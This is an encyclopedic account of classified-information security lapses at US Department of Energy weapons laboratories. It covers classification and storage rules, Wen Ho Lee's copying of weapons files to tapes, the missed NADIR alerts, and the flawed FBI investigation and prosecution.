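# Security lapses at the US Department of Energy's national laboratories

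## Who runs the laboratories and how their secrets are protected

The US Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, three of which design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. Since the 1970s these sites have repeatedly lost track of classified papers, disks and computer files, and official inquiries have documented the lapses in unusual detail. This record is newly relevant because the same sites are taking on AI computing. An AI model is also a file, and anyone who copies its weights, the numbers it consists of, can run it. *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) describes a joint project of the computer maker HPE, the chip company NVIDIA and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency within the department that oversees the weapons laboratories.

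### The laboratories and their contractors

Most of the 17 laboratories do mainly unclassified science. Fermilab, near Chicago, studies particle physics. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, does civilian research but also holds a large store of classified data. In a 2025 order quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, the Energy Secretary listed the laboratories' main missions as energy innovation, scientific discovery, nuclear security and environmental clean-up.

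The three weapons laboratories are Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which has its main sites in Albuquerque and Livermore. According to NNSA's *Locations*, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore are responsible for the nuclear explosives package, the part of a weapon that produces the nuclear explosion, while Sandia develops the non-nuclear components and does the systems engineering for every US nuclear weapon.

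Plants make and handle the objects that the laboratories design. Pantex, near Amarillo in Texas, assembles weapons, takes them apart and stores plutonium pits, the cores of warheads. Y-12, in Oak Ridge, is the country's only source of weapon components made of enriched uranium. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* lists nine main sites in seven states, most of them laboratories or plants. Plants hold secrets too, and Los Alamos works with plutonium, but the difference in emphasis matters for security because guards can check for missing metal by weighing and counting it, while a thief can copy a design without removing the original.

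The government owns all nine sites, and contractors run them. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory traces this arrangement to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that took over the bomb programme after the Second World War. The contractor at each site hires the scientists, guards and security staff, while NNSA supervises through a federal field office at or near the site. The Government Accountability Office's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October 2026, put the contractors' workforce at about 70,000 people and the agency's annual budget at $25 billion. NNSA's own staff peaked at 1,991 early in fiscal year 2025 and then fell by 236, leaving roughly one federal employee for every 40 contractor employees.

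Los Alamos has had three operating contractors. The University of California ran it from its wartime beginnings until 2006. According to Baker and Hamilton's *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000), a review that the two former members of Congress wrote for the president, the university's contract at the time made it responsible for security and tied part of its payment to performance. Los Alamos National Security, a company that the university formed with Bechtel and two other firms, took over in 2006. NNSA awarded the work to Triad National Security on 8 June 2018 (*Contract No. 89233218CNA000001*, 2018). The university remains involved as a partner in Triad, alongside the research organisation Battelle and the Texas A&M University System.

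Because contractors do the work, the department's orders reach laboratory staff through the contracts, after delays that vary. The department approved its current security order, the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), known as Order 470.7, on 5 August 2026. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, which lists the directives in that laboratory's contract, dates the order's addition to 18 August. An earlier order on managing security programmes took much longer to reach Los Alamos. NNSA's *Modification No. P00231* (2026) added it to Triad's contract in January 2026, thirteen months after its issue, and Order 470.7 cancelled it seven months later. A contractor remains bound by a cancelled order until someone amends the contract. The new order accompanied a broader effort to revise and cut the department's directives. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE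 Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) counts about 58 directives that the department revised or cancelled in the first phase, 34 of them in Berkeley's contract.

### Levels, categories and clearances

Classified information carries two labels, a level and a category. The level indicates how much harm disclosure could do. According to *SEC301*, a Sandia National Laboratories course that staff with a Q clearance must repeat every 24 months, disclosing Confidential information could damage national security, disclosing Secret information could damage it seriously, and disclosing Top Secret information could cause "exceptionally grave damage".

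The category describes the subject. Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy. The Atomic Energy Act protects it. National Security Information, the category most other federal agencies work with, covers subjects such as military operations and intelligence, and is based on a presidential order. A weapon design document might therefore be marked "Secret Restricted Data". A derivative classifier, a colleague trained in a particular subject and with access to the official guides, decides which labels apply.

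A Q clearance makes a person eligible for the most sensitive Restricted Data, but to read a particular item they also need any special approval it carries and a need-to-know, meaning that their work requires it. The Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) sets out such special approvals for two groups of data, Sigma 14 and Sigma 15, which concern the features that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. Need-to-know is harder to enforce than a clearance because it depends on the judgement of whoever controls the file, while a guard can check a clearance on a badge.

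### The path of a classified file

From 2011 until August 2026, Order 471.6 set the department's rules for protecting files such as a weapons laboratory physicist's calculation about a warhead. Its best-known version is the Department of Energy's *Administrative Change to DOE O 471.6 Admin Chg 2, Information Security* (2015). Order 470.7, which replaced it, dropped most of the detail and relies on federal regulations and on a security plan that each site draws up and a federal official approves. The older order still shows most clearly what the protections are and where each can fail.

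Protecting a document starts with marking it correctly. Until a classifier has reviewed a draft, the physicist who wrote it must protect it at the highest level it might deserve, and afterwards must label it according to the review. Documents containing Restricted Data, unlike those containing National Security Information, do not need marks on each paragraph, so a reader cannot always tell which passages are secret. If the label is wrong or missing, colleagues may handle the document as unclassified. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), a panel of outside advisers, reported that in the department's early years people had found documents detailing the most advanced weapon designs on library shelves open to the public at Los Alamos.

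Classified papers must be kept in an approved safe, a vault or a "vault-type room" (a secure room where classified material can be stored in the open) when no authorised person has them in hand. Top Secret papers in a safe need either an alarm that brings guards within 15 minutes or a guard's inspection at least every two hours. Secret papers need neither if the safe or vault is inside a controlled zone called a limited area. Staff must record each opening and closing, and must change the combination if someone without the right access may know it. These measures work against outsiders, but an insider who knows the combination can take something out without telling anyone, and a shared vault makes that harder to notice. The emergency team whose hard drives went missing at Los Alamos in 2000 shared its vault with another programme, and Baker and Hamilton recommended sign-out procedures and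 an end to such sharing.

The electronic version of the calculation may be kept only on computers approved for its level and category, on networks separate from the office system and the internet. If the physicist sends it to another site, the computers at both ends need that approval. The separation fails when someone moves a file off the classified network, by mistake or on purpose, or when a classified computer still has a way to send or copy data out. For example, the Department of Energy's Inspector General reported in *Internal Controls over Accountable Classified Removable Electronic Media* that a research partner of Oak Ridge had not disabled ports on classified computers that could write data to removable devices.

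Scientists sometimes need a portable copy of classified data, for fieldwork or as a backup. The rules limit copies to the minimum that the work requires and restrict which equipment may make them. Each extra copy increases the chance of a loss, and nobody will notice if an unrecorded copy disappears. The two Los Alamos drives were each about the size of a deck of cards, and officials regarded their contents as correctly labelled Secret Restricted Data. Baker and Hamilton did not dispute the label, but argued that storing so many secrets in one small object made its loss more dangerous than the label indicated.

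Most classified holdings have never been subject to inventory, so no routine count would reveal the theft of an ordinary Secret design report from a safe. Inventories cover only "accountable" items, which are Top Secret material, Secret Restricted Data stored outside a limited area, and a few special groups such as Sigma 14. Sandia National Laboratories gives each accountable item a barcode, tracks its location in a database and checks it every year, but describes such items as a small percentage of its classified holdings. By contrast, the Department of Energy counts most plutonium by the gram.

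The department tightened this rule for removable classified media in 2004, after a run of incidents. It made all such media containing Secret Restricted Data or anything higher accountable, and required trained custodians and tamper-indicating devices on the safes. *Implementation of an Electronic Media Security System* (2005), a paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, described staff checking every item against a list each week. At Oak Ridge, however, inspectors found eight items that nobody had entered in the system, and a supposed inventory that the record of the safe's openings did not support. By 2015 the department's list of accountable material no longer named removable media as a class.

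The last step is destruction. Nobody should be able to recover information from the remains, and a second cleared person must watch the destruction of an accountable item. If staff destroy a disk without recording it, its absence later looks like theft. Signing the record but keeping the disk leaves a secret outside the inventory. Delaying destruction also creates work. Y-12's *ACREM heats up* described custodians who faced five hours or more of inventory and paperwork one day each week for hard drives that nobody needed, because the plant had no approved way to destroy them.

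### Four outcomes that are easily confused

When something goes wrong at any of these steps, the department records an incident of security concern. Order 470.7 divides incidents into two types. An infraction is a breach of procedure that caused no loss or compromise but could if left uncorrected. A violation is an event that involved, or may have involved, loss or compromise. Public debate needs finer distinctions, because violations vary widely in seriousness.

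The mildest outcome is a broken rule. The eight unlisted items at Oak Ridge were in safes approved for classified material, and the inspectors reported no sign that anyone had taken them. An item unaccounted for is more serious because nobody can say where it is, although it may have been misfiled or destroyed without a record. More serious still is possible exposure, when an unauthorised person had the opportunity to see or copy a secret and investigators cannot establish whether anyone did. The Los Alamos drives belong in this category because finding them did not prove that nobody had copied them. Baker and Hamilton wrote that they did not know what had happened to the drives while they were missing.

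A proven transfer to an adversary requires evidence that a foreign power or another hostile party received the information. For example, Klaus Fuchs confessed in 1950 to passing bomb secrets from wartime Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. Disclosure alone does not prove such a transfer, because the recipient may be a colleague who lacked a need-to-know. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) treats loss, possible compromise and unauthorised disclosure as separate events, and requires an inquiry into the damage from any of them.

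Official incident totals are therefore a poor measure of how many secrets have leaked. They are also hard to compare between sites because, under Order 470.7, a local security official develops each site's criteria for handling incidents. That official may be a contractor's employee, and the site's plan needs federal approval.

### Who checks

Apart from the field offices, the main sources of public evidence on laboratory security include the Inspector General and GAO. The Inspector General, an independent office inside the department, audits programmes, inspects sites and investigates suspected wrongdoing. GAO works for Congress and tends to examine how the department manages a problem across many sites, including whether it has enough staff.

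The Office of Enterprise Assessments is part of the department but outside the chain of command that runs the laboratories. Its staff test security and computer defences at the sites, and its enforcement arm investigates breaches by contractors, who can be fined. An earlier, similar oversight office, which the Energy Secretary set up in 1999, helped respond to the missing drives. Baker and Hamilton found that the department's overseers had reacted quickly and thoroughly but had not spotted the specific weaknesses beforehand. Their interviews also suggested that fear of prosecution had begun to make Los Alamos employees less candid with inspectors.

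## How Wen Ho Lee copied weapons files onto tapes

Wen Ho Lee, a specialist in applied mathematics and fluid dynamics, worked from 1982 to 1998 in X Division, the part of Los Alamos that designs thermonuclear weapons. In 1993 and 1994 he moved a large collection of weapons files from the laboratory's classified computers to its unclassified ones, and then onto portable tapes. He made one more tape in 1997. Los Alamos did not discover the copying until March 1999, while the FBI was investigating Lee over the suspected leak to China of information about the W88 warhead.

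Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI Director Louis Freeh described how Lee copied the files in a joint statement to the Senate, *Investigation and Prosecution of Dr. Wen Ho Lee* (Reno and Freeh, 2000). The statement gives the prosecution's version of a case that never reached trial, because Lee pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts. Its account of the transfers is well supported. The laboratory's computers had logged them, and Lee's lawyers, who at first denied that he had made any tapes, later conceded that he had. The evidence about his motive is much weaker.

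### What the files were

Weapon designers at Los Alamos rely on computer simulation, and Lee copied all three kinds of file that a simulation needs. Source codes are the programs that calculate how a weapon behaves as it explodes. An input deck describes a particular weapon, including its materials and exact dimensions. Data files contain the physical properties of those materials and measurements from past nuclear tests.

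A modern nuclear weapon has a primary, in which conventional explosives compress plutonium, and a secondary, which is compressed by the primary's energy and produces most of the yield. Lee copied codes for both, according to testimony in the Attorney General's Review Team's *Final Report* (2000), a Justice Department review of how the FBI had handled the case. The input decks covered weapons from early atomic bombs to the most modern warheads. Some of the codes were in two versions, one for Cray supercomputers and one for less powerful computers.

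The files Lee copied came to just over 800 megabytes, equivalent to about 400,000 printed pages. Each tape could hold 150 megabytes.

### Four partitions and a shared file store

Los Alamos ran one large computer network for users with very different clearances. It divided the network into four partitions, as Jackson, DuBois and Stallings explained in *NADIR* (1990). The Open partition was for unclassified, non-sensitive work, and its users did not need a clearance. The Administrative partition held sensitive but unclassified data, such as records covered by privacy law. The National Security partition held the Defense Department's classified data, and the Secure partition held the Energy Department's, including weapon designs. Each main computer belonged to only one partition.

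A central store called the Common File System, however, served every partition, and until the mid-1990s it kept classified and unclassified files on the same equipment. Software separated them using a designation attached to each file. Someone in the Secure partition could open unclassified files, but someone in the Open partition could not open classified ones.

Scientists had good reasons to move files in both directions. The Secure partition had more computing power, so an X Division physicist might send an unclassified problem there and bring the results back afterwards. Moving a file to a lower partition required a dedicated computer, which Reno and Freeh call Machine C. It blocked files marked as classified, but it relied on the user's marking and could not check the contents.

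### From the classified side to tape

Lee first gathered files on the classified side and packed them into 19 archives, each of which could hold thousands of smaller files. The need-to-know rule should have limited what he could collect. According to Reno and Freeh, he had no direct part in much of the work the files came from, and colleagues were ready to testify that nobody had a work-related reason to assemble them that way. The computers still gave him access, and belonging to X Division seems to have been enough to get it.

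He then saved the archives again with the typed instruction "CL=U", which set their classification level to unclassified. Every later step depended on this label, which the system let the user choose. The procedure that Reno and Freeh describe did not require a classifier or anyone else to approve the change.

Once the label was altered, Machine C let the files through to the Open partition, where Lee stored them in a directory under his own name. The process was cumbersome by design, and the logs show that he spent hours on failed attempts before it worked. Each transfer took a series of deliberate commands, which is the strongest evidence that he did not copy the files by accident.

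The files were now on a system connected to the internet. A skilled hacker, or anyone with Lee's password and his "Z number", the identifier that Los Alamos assigned to each employee, could have opened them from anywhere in the world. Most of the files stayed there until early 1999. The Attorney General's Review Team found that Los Alamos scientists would have recognised the files as classified from their names alone, but nobody asked them to look.

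In 1993 and 1994, X Division scientists did not have their own tape drives and needed help from one of the division's computer specialists to copy files to tape. Lee went instead to an employee in another division, who showed him how to log on to a computer there and make tapes. That computer could not access the Secure partition, so Lee could not have used it to copy the files if they had still been in that partition.

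Lee labelled the tapes from these two years A to M. Nine of the 13 contained classified data, taken from 17 of the 19 archives. According to Reno and Freeh, he spent nearly 40 hours downloading, spread over 70 days.

Los Alamos later closed this route for reasons unrelated to Lee. By January 1995 it had split the file store into two physically separate systems, which made it almost impossible to pass a file directly between them. But the laboratory also began to let users attach tape drives to classified computers, and computer staff installed one on Lee's. He no longer had to change a label or borrow a machine, and in 1997 he used the drive to copy a current weapon design code and its supporting libraries straight from the classified system onto Tape N. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) called the installation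 incomprehensible, because Lee was by then the prime suspect in an espionage investigation.

### Alerts that nobody followed up

Los Alamos had software intended to catch this kind of behaviour. The Network Anomaly Detection and Intrusion Reporter (NADIR) summarised each user's activity every week and compared it with rules that drew on the experience of security staff. In 1992, the year before Lee began, the system's designers, Hochberg, Jackson and colleagues, wrote in *NADIR* that a large number of file movements into the Open partition was one sign that someone might be trying to disclose secrets.

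The monitoring software, NADIR, flagged Lee in 1993 for the quantity of files he was moving, but nobody asked him why. The Energy Department later told the Senate Judiciary Committee that NADIR was new and that many scientists were transferring data because the laboratory was changing its computing arrangements. A burst of transfers therefore looked ordinary. An average of 180 users a week exceeded the system's thresholds, or more than 9,000 alerts a year, and Los Alamos had one investigator to look into them.

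Hochberg and colleagues had acknowledged that most of the people NADIR flagged were innocent, but they considered this acceptable as long as the weekly list was short enough to review quickly. The list had 180 names, too many for one person to do more than sample.

The Senate Judiciary Committee suggested checking the flagged names against the list of people already under investigation. This would not have helped in 1993, when the FBI had no open inquiry into Lee. It might have helped in 1994, after one began, but the NADIR records for that year are missing. It would have picked him out in 1997, when the system flagged him again during a full investigation. The FBI learned of both alerts in April 1999.

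### Locked doors and deleted files

On 23 December 1998, after Lee took a lie-detector test, Los Alamos suspended his access to X Division and to his computer accounts there. It told him to report to an office in T Division, a less secure part of the laboratory. He heard of the suspension at about 5 p.m. Between 9.36 and 9.39 that evening he tried five times to enter the secure area, first by a stairwell and then by a lift, and he tried again at about 3.30 the next morning. Reno and Freeh count 18 attempts up to 10 February 1999.

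His attempts on the first evening failed, but he apparently got in later. The Senate Judiciary Committee, relying on press reports, says he walked in behind employees of the division and once, in January, got permission from a security office that did not know of the ban. The laboratory had records of his attempts, but the FBI said it did not learn of them until March 2000.

He regained his computer access even more easily. On 4 January he asked the help desk to reactivate his account, and the staff, who did not know that security officials had blocked it, did so.

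Lee began deleting the files from the Open partition on 20 January, three days after an FBI interview. Two days later he asked the help desk why deleted files were "not going away". The staff explained that the system kept backup copies for a few days in case of mistakes, and told him how to delete those too. On 10 February, after the FBI told him he had failed a second lie-detector test, he deleted another 310 files. He also borrowed a T Division colleague's tape drive, saying he had unclassified work to do. He used it to delete three classified files from a tape, which he put back on his shelf. The deletions ended on 17 February.

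He left too much behind for this to succeed. In March investigators found a one-page printout in his X Division office listing the files in the open directory, and by the end of the month specialists had recovered the directory's entire contents from the laboratory's archive. An FBI agent later testified that they had come within days of losing the material permanently. On 10 April agents found a notebook at Lee's home with an index of Tapes A to M, giving the name and size of each file, and keystroke-by-keystroke instructions for the downloading. Investigators therefore know a good deal about the contents of tapes they have never seen.

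### How sensitive the files were

The government described the loss in extreme terms. Stephen Younger, who ran nuclear weapons work at Los Alamos, testified in December 1999 that the files could "change the global strategic balance" if they reached the wrong hands and someone there knew how to use them. He said the codes incorporated the results of a thousand nuclear tests. Richard Krajcik, the deputy director of X Division, called the codes "crown jewels" and said that, apart from Lee's private copy, the collection existed only at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore.

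Experts for the defence disagreed. John Richter, a retired Los Alamos weapon designer, testified in August 2000 that about 99 per cent of the information was already in the open literature. Harold Agnew, a former director of the laboratory, doubted that the codes would make much difference to the nuclear balance even if China had them. Reno and Freeh answered that the defence experts had admitted they had not reviewed the tapes, and that disproving their claims at a trial would have meant revealing more secrets. A percentage is also a weak measure of harm, because most of the physics in a weapons code can be in textbooks while the small remainder, such as corrections derived from tests or the dimensions of a working warhead, is what a foreign designer lacks.

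The defence had a better argument about how Los Alamos had marked the files. When Lee copied them, they were marked PARD, for "protect as restricted data", a designation the laboratory used for large volumes of computer output that nobody had reviewed item by item. Staff had to keep such material on classified systems but could handle it less strictly than a document stamped Secret. The government classified the files as Secret or Confidential Restricted Data only after Lee's dismissal. Reno and Freeh told the Senate that the classification had not changed, but they were comparing September 2000 with the months before the indictment, not with 1993.

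The PARD marking weakens the claim that Lee must have known he was handling the country's most sensitive secrets, because the laboratory had not labelled the files that way. It does not excuse what he did, since PARD files did not belong on an open network.

A technical expert helping the FBI gave a more moderate assessment in April 1999, well before the indictment. The expert said that the files would not be enough for a foreign power to build or duplicate American weapons, but would significantly improve its programme and save it years of research and testing. This is probably the most reliable of the three views, because it is consistent with Younger's proviso about a skilled user and was given before either side had to persuade a court.

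### Lee's explanation and the missing tapes

Lee said that the tapes were backups. He had lost work during an earlier change of computer systems at Los Alamos and wanted to avoid losing more. The laboratory was reorganising its computers in 1993, which lends his explanation some support. But it does not explain why he collected so much material outside his own work, or why someone had removed the classification markings from three paper documents in his office, in one case by cutting them off the top and bottom of every page.

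Reno and Freeh also mention evidence that Lee was looking for jobs overseas during the same period, so he may have wanted a reference library to take with him. He may also have been spying, but a spy would have had little reason to leave the files under his own name for more than five years, and the FBI found no direct evidence that he gave classified information to a foreign government.

Investigators recovered three of the ten tapes that had held classified data, all three from Lee's T Division office. The other seven, including the one from 1997, are missing. Just before pleading guilty in September 2000, Lee disclosed that he had also copied some of the tapes, so 14 or more could be unaccounted for. Reno and Freeh admitted that the government would probably never have learned of the copies without the plea negotiations.

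Lee maintains that he destroyed the missing tapes. Westword's *Spies, Lies & Portable Tapes* reports that his lawyers said he did so when he was fired in March 1999, and that the FBI checked every storage locker and safe deposit box in New Mexico in case he had not. Lee later told investigators that the tapes were still in his X Division office on 23 December 1998, the day he lost access. If so, the government could have collected them that afternoon. Lee had also asked a colleague to fetch a box from that office, and the colleague took it to laboratory security. The Senate Judiciary Committee raised the possibility that security staff then returned the box with the tapes inside, and the FBI did not say whether they had.

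The files had also been on the open network, so even proof that Lee destroyed every tape would not establish whether the secrets got out. During a trip to Taiwan in 1998, Lee connected to his directory on that network and copied two unclassified files from one of the archives to the computer he was using. The Attorney General's Review Team reported that the FBI could not tell from the available logs whether he, or someone else with his password, had taken classified files in the same way.

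## The Wen Ho Lee investigation and prosecution

The FBI found out about Lee's tapes while investigating whether he had given China information about the W88, the compact thermonuclear warhead on the Navy's Trident II missiles. It had suspected him of this since 1996 but never established that he had done it. The investigators who first named him had searched too few places to identify anyone, and the FBI agents who took over missed the copying for years.

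### A document from China

In 1995 American scientists studying China's nuclear programme became concerned about how quickly its warheads were improving. That summer a Chinese national gave the US government a large cache of papers. The most important, later called the "walk-in" document, was a 74-page plan, dated 1988, to modernise China's nuclear forces. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it contained dozens of facts about American warheads, including the W88, most of them in a two-page chart. The CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent the visitor, but analysts agreed that the document held secret American design information.

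The Energy Department convened a panel of weapon designers and intelligence analysts to assess the loss. The panel's members agreed that China had made rapid progress and had obtained classified data, but they disagreed about whether the data explained the progress. This question affected the search for the source. If China owed its advances to a wholesale transfer of the W88 design, one person with deep access had probably handed over a great deal at once. If China had instead obtained scattered facts about several warheads, they could have come from different people in different places over many years.

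The department gave the FBI the first version and never shared the panel's conclusions, which were much more limited. The Attorney General's Review Team, led by federal prosecutor Randy Bellows, found that department staff had made significant misrepresentations to the FBI at the start of the investigation. Censors removed the exact wording from the public version of the team's report, so outsiders cannot judge how much the department's account differed from the panel's conclusions.

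### How the search narrowed to Lee

Between September 1995 and May 1996 the department carried out what it called an administrative inquiry. Bellows's team examined it in a chapter of its report, *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*. The original plan was to list everyone who had worked with W88 information, compare the list with records of travel to China and contact with Chinese visitors, and give the FBI the names that appeared in both.

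The department had one investigator on the inquiry, and the FBI lent an experienced agent who spent only a few weeks on it. They interviewed just three people, to avoid alerting a spy, and spent two weeks at Los Alamos and two weeks at Lawrence Livermore reading records. At Los Alamos they found 70 employees who had travelled to China, and made a shorter list of those who had also had access to W88 data.

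Investigators could find suspects only in the places they searched, and W88 data had spread well beyond Los Alamos. Sandia had worked on turning the design into a usable weapon, and the department's headquarters and Albuquerque office also had the information. The department had no authority to investigate organisations outside its control. A Los Alamos scientist told the investigators that many people had access during the five or six years of design and testing, but none of the known drafts of their report mentioned this.

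The investigators never examined Sandia, the department's headquarters or the Pantex plant. At Livermore, a scientist searched only one vault for them, though the laboratory's vaults may have held more than 100,000 documents. The department's investigator then ruled out all of Livermore based on an answer from someone there who had misunderstood a question about dates.

By November 1998 the FBI's Albuquerque office had learned that roughly 250 people a year had access to W88 information. One of its supervisors, who called the inquiry's report "a piece of junk", later thought there could be 300 suspects. Lee may have been the closest match at Los Alamos, but nobody had checked most of the other people with access, so this was weak evidence that he was the source. The source might also never have travelled to China, or there might have been several sources.

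In March 1996 the FBI agent on the inquiry wrote a plan for the investigation that he believed had to follow, with leads at Livermore, Sandia, Pantex, Rocky Flats (a weapons plant in Colorado), the Albuquerque office and headquarters. The department's investigator cut much of the plan, but in his 89-page draft, marked "pending", he still warned that the team had to review records at several other locations. Editors at the department then reduced the draft to 41 pages plus attachments, marked "closed". They removed the warning and the rest of the plan, and dropped a third suspect without any new investigation. The final text named Lee and his wife Sylvia, who had also worked at Los Alamos, as "the most logical suspects". The FBI agent's name was on the cover, though he had never seen this version.

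On 30 May 1996, two days after receiving the report, the FBI opened a full investigation of the Lees and nobody else. In December 1997, FBI headquarters told the Albuquerque office to look at other people the report had named. The office ignored the instruction, and headquarters did not insist on it until March 1999.

The Senate Judiciary Committee judged the inquiry less harshly. It noted that the final report still said other employees might be suspects and urged the FBI to take over, and it blamed the FBI for treating the inquiry as conclusive when it was only a starting point. The FBI could have done more, starting with debriefing its own agent, which nobody did. But it could not easily follow leads that the Energy Department had deleted, and the claim that the department had exhausted its own leads was false.

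### Earlier contacts with the FBI

Lee's past gave investigators reason to suspect him. In December 1982, in a call the FBI was monitoring, he telephoned a former Livermore scientist suspected by the FBI of passing secrets to China and offered to find out who had informed on him. When agents questioned Lee the following year, he denied making the call until they showed that they knew about it. He also admitted sending documents to Taiwan's representative office in Washington. The documents were unclassified but subject to export controls and marked as not for foreign distribution. Lee then helped the FBI with its case against the other scientist, and agents closed the file on Lee in March 1984. The department's security office had recommended in 1982 that his access to secrets be removed, but he kept it.

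Lee came to the FBI's attention again in 1994, when a senior Chinese weapons scientist visited Los Alamos and greeted him warmly. Lee had never reported knowing the man, although the rules required him to. A source told the FBI that the visitor had said Lee "came to Beijing and helped us a lot", and that the help concerned computer codes used in fluid dynamics, which matter to thermonuclear design. Bellows's team criticized the inquiry but agreed that Lee's record justified a full investigation.

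The 1994 lead was about codes, which Lee was copying at the time, and was unrelated to the W88. The FBI put it aside in November 1995 to wait for the department's inquiry, and when it resumed work it pursued the W88 theory instead. That case was weaker, and it gave agents no particular reason to look at what Lee was doing with software.

Both Lees had also helped the FBI. Between 1985 and 1991 Sylvia Lee gave it information about visiting Chinese scientists. When the FBI made its case for surveillance in 1997, it counted her close ties to those delegations against the couple. It also stated that it had not used Wen Ho Lee's help in the earlier investigation, but its own records show that it had.

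### The refused surveillance application

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the FBI to monitor a suspected foreign agent in the United States if a special court finds probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis for the suspicion. Lawyers in a Justice Department office must approve an application before it goes to the court. In the summer of 1997 the FBI sent them a memorandum setting out its case, and one of them used it to draft an application. On 12 August the lawyers refused to submit it, saying that the FBI had not shown that the Lees had passed on the W88 data and had little evidence that they were currently spying.

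The FBI appealed to Attorney General Reno, who passed the matter to an official with almost no experience of such cases. He applied a test used for ordinary criminal wiretaps and upheld the refusal, and nobody told Reno. Justice Department officials later said that the court approved about 800 applications a year and that they could not recall it rejecting one.

The Senate committee and Bellows's team both concluded that the lawyers had been wrong to require proof that the Lees were the source of the leak. Prosecutors would need that proof at a trial, but the lawyers demanded it before an investigation. The application also relied on the department's misstatements about what China had obtained, which weakens the Senate's complaint. Bellows's team said that nobody who knew the truth could have submitted the application to any court. The lawyers were therefore right to be uneasy about the W88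 theory, even though they misapplied the law to the facts they had.

The Senate committee also argued that surveillance could have exposed and stopped the copying in 1997. Surveillance might have led agents to the files on the open network. The application did not ask for computer monitoring, although officials later said any approved plan would have included it. But Lee had made 13 of his 14 tapes by the end of 1994, so agents could at best have learned of those tapes sooner, while he still had them.

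### The computer that nobody searched

Agents had an easier way to find the files, because Lee had signed a form in April 1995 acknowledging that the laboratory monitored and recorded activity on its network and that using the network meant consenting to this. In November 1996 the FBI asked Terry Craig, the counterintelligence team leader at Los Alamos, about access to Lee's computer. Craig apparently did not know about the form until 1999, and it was in neither Lee's security file nor his personnel file. FBI lawyers, who had not seen the form, advised that agents needed a surveillance order.

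No court decided whether the form would have covered an FBI search, but Bellows's team thought the law was clear enough to conclude that Lee had no justifiable expectation of privacy and that the FBI could have searched his files at any time from 1996 to 1998, and even in 1994 or 1995. At the least, agents could have asked for the records of the laboratory's monitoring software, which had flagged Lee in 1993. The failure to do either was worse than the refused application, because neither step required approval from outside the FBI and the laboratory.

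Part of the explanation is that nobody treated the case as important. For much of the investigation, it was the lowest priority in the Albuquerque office's foreign intelligence programme, which was the office's fourth-lowest priority. After the surveillance request was refused, FBI headquarters took four months to send a new 15-step plan. Albuquerque took almost eleven more months to reply, and by then had seriously pursued only two of the steps.

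In a sting in August 1998, an undercover agent posing as a Chinese official telephoned Lee and asked to meet him at a hotel. Lee agreed, but called back about ten minutes later to decline, saying that he would have to report the meeting. The next day he accepted a contact number from the caller. When counterintelligence staff asked about the approach, he did not mention the number or the hotel. The result was ambiguous, but the Albuquerque office used it to support a second request for surveillance. A supervisor at headquarters rejected the request without showing it to the Justice Department.

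### Access to secrets and a misread test

At first the FBI wanted Lee to keep his access to classified information, because removing it might have alerted him. In August 1997 Director Freeh told the Deputy Energy Secretary that the department should no longer leave Lee's access in place for the FBI's sake, and he told the Energy Secretary the same in October. The department did nothing for over a year. In the meantime Lee could use X Division's classified computers and a vault with about 50,000 classified documents. According to Bellows's team, officials should have asked what Lee had access to instead of focusing on his current work.

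On 23 December 1998, when Lee returned from a trip to Taiwan, the department finally had a contractor, Wackenhut, give him a lie-detector test and suspended his access to X Division. The timing seems to have had more to do with Congress than with Lee. A House committee was about to report on Chinese espionage, and an FBI memo written five days earlier recorded that the department wanted to "neutralize" his access before the report came out. The department's counterintelligence chief, Ed Curran, denied any connection, but several FBI and laboratory officials contradicted him.

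Wackenhut's examiners reported that Lee had passed the polygraph test. On 22 January 1999 the head of the FBI's Albuquerque office wrote that Lee did not appear to be the person who had leaked the W88 data, and the FBI considered closing the case. But neither the Energy Department's quality reviewer nor the Defense Department's polygraph institute could confirm the result. FBI examiners then judged that Lee had failed some questions or that the test was at best inconclusive. Richard Keifer, a former head of the FBI's polygraph programme, told CBS News in 2000 that the scores were "crystal clear" in Lee's favour, but after studying the charts he called them inconclusive.

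The Senate Judiciary Committee was right that Lee did not pass the polygraph, but Keifer and another expert found that the examiners had worded the questions badly, so the charts could not show whether he was lying. The practical damage came from people reading the charts with confidence. Investigators relaxed after the first reading, just when Lee was trying to get back into his office. Lee later said the tapes were still there when he lost access.

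The FBI gave Lee its own polygraph test on 10 February. The first results were inconclusive. After rewording two questions, the examiner judged his denials about weapons codes and W88 information to be deceptive. Lee then admitted helping Chinese scientists solve a mathematical problem. He accepted that they could use the solution in weapons work, but said that none of it was classified.

### The Cox Committee and the dismissal

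The House committee, chaired by the Republican congressman Christopher Cox, completed a secret report in January 1999 and published a censored version on 25 May. It said China had stolen classified information on the warhead of every intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missile that the United States then deployed. The report clearly referred to Lee's case but did not name him.

Some of the committee's claims were well founded. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which was sceptical of the more alarming accounts, agreed that the walk-in document contained highly sensitive facts about seven American warheads. Critics objected to the committee's inferences about what China had gained from having such secrets. An official intelligence assessment in April 1999 concluded that espionage had probably sped up China's weapons development, but that nobody could separate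 its contribution from those of open publications, contacts between scientists and China's own research. In December, a group of Stanford University scholars, including the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, argued that the committee had not supported its central claims about stolen designs with evidence. The committee's strongest claim was that China had secret data, but the committee could not show that the data came from a weapons laboratory, let alone from Lee.

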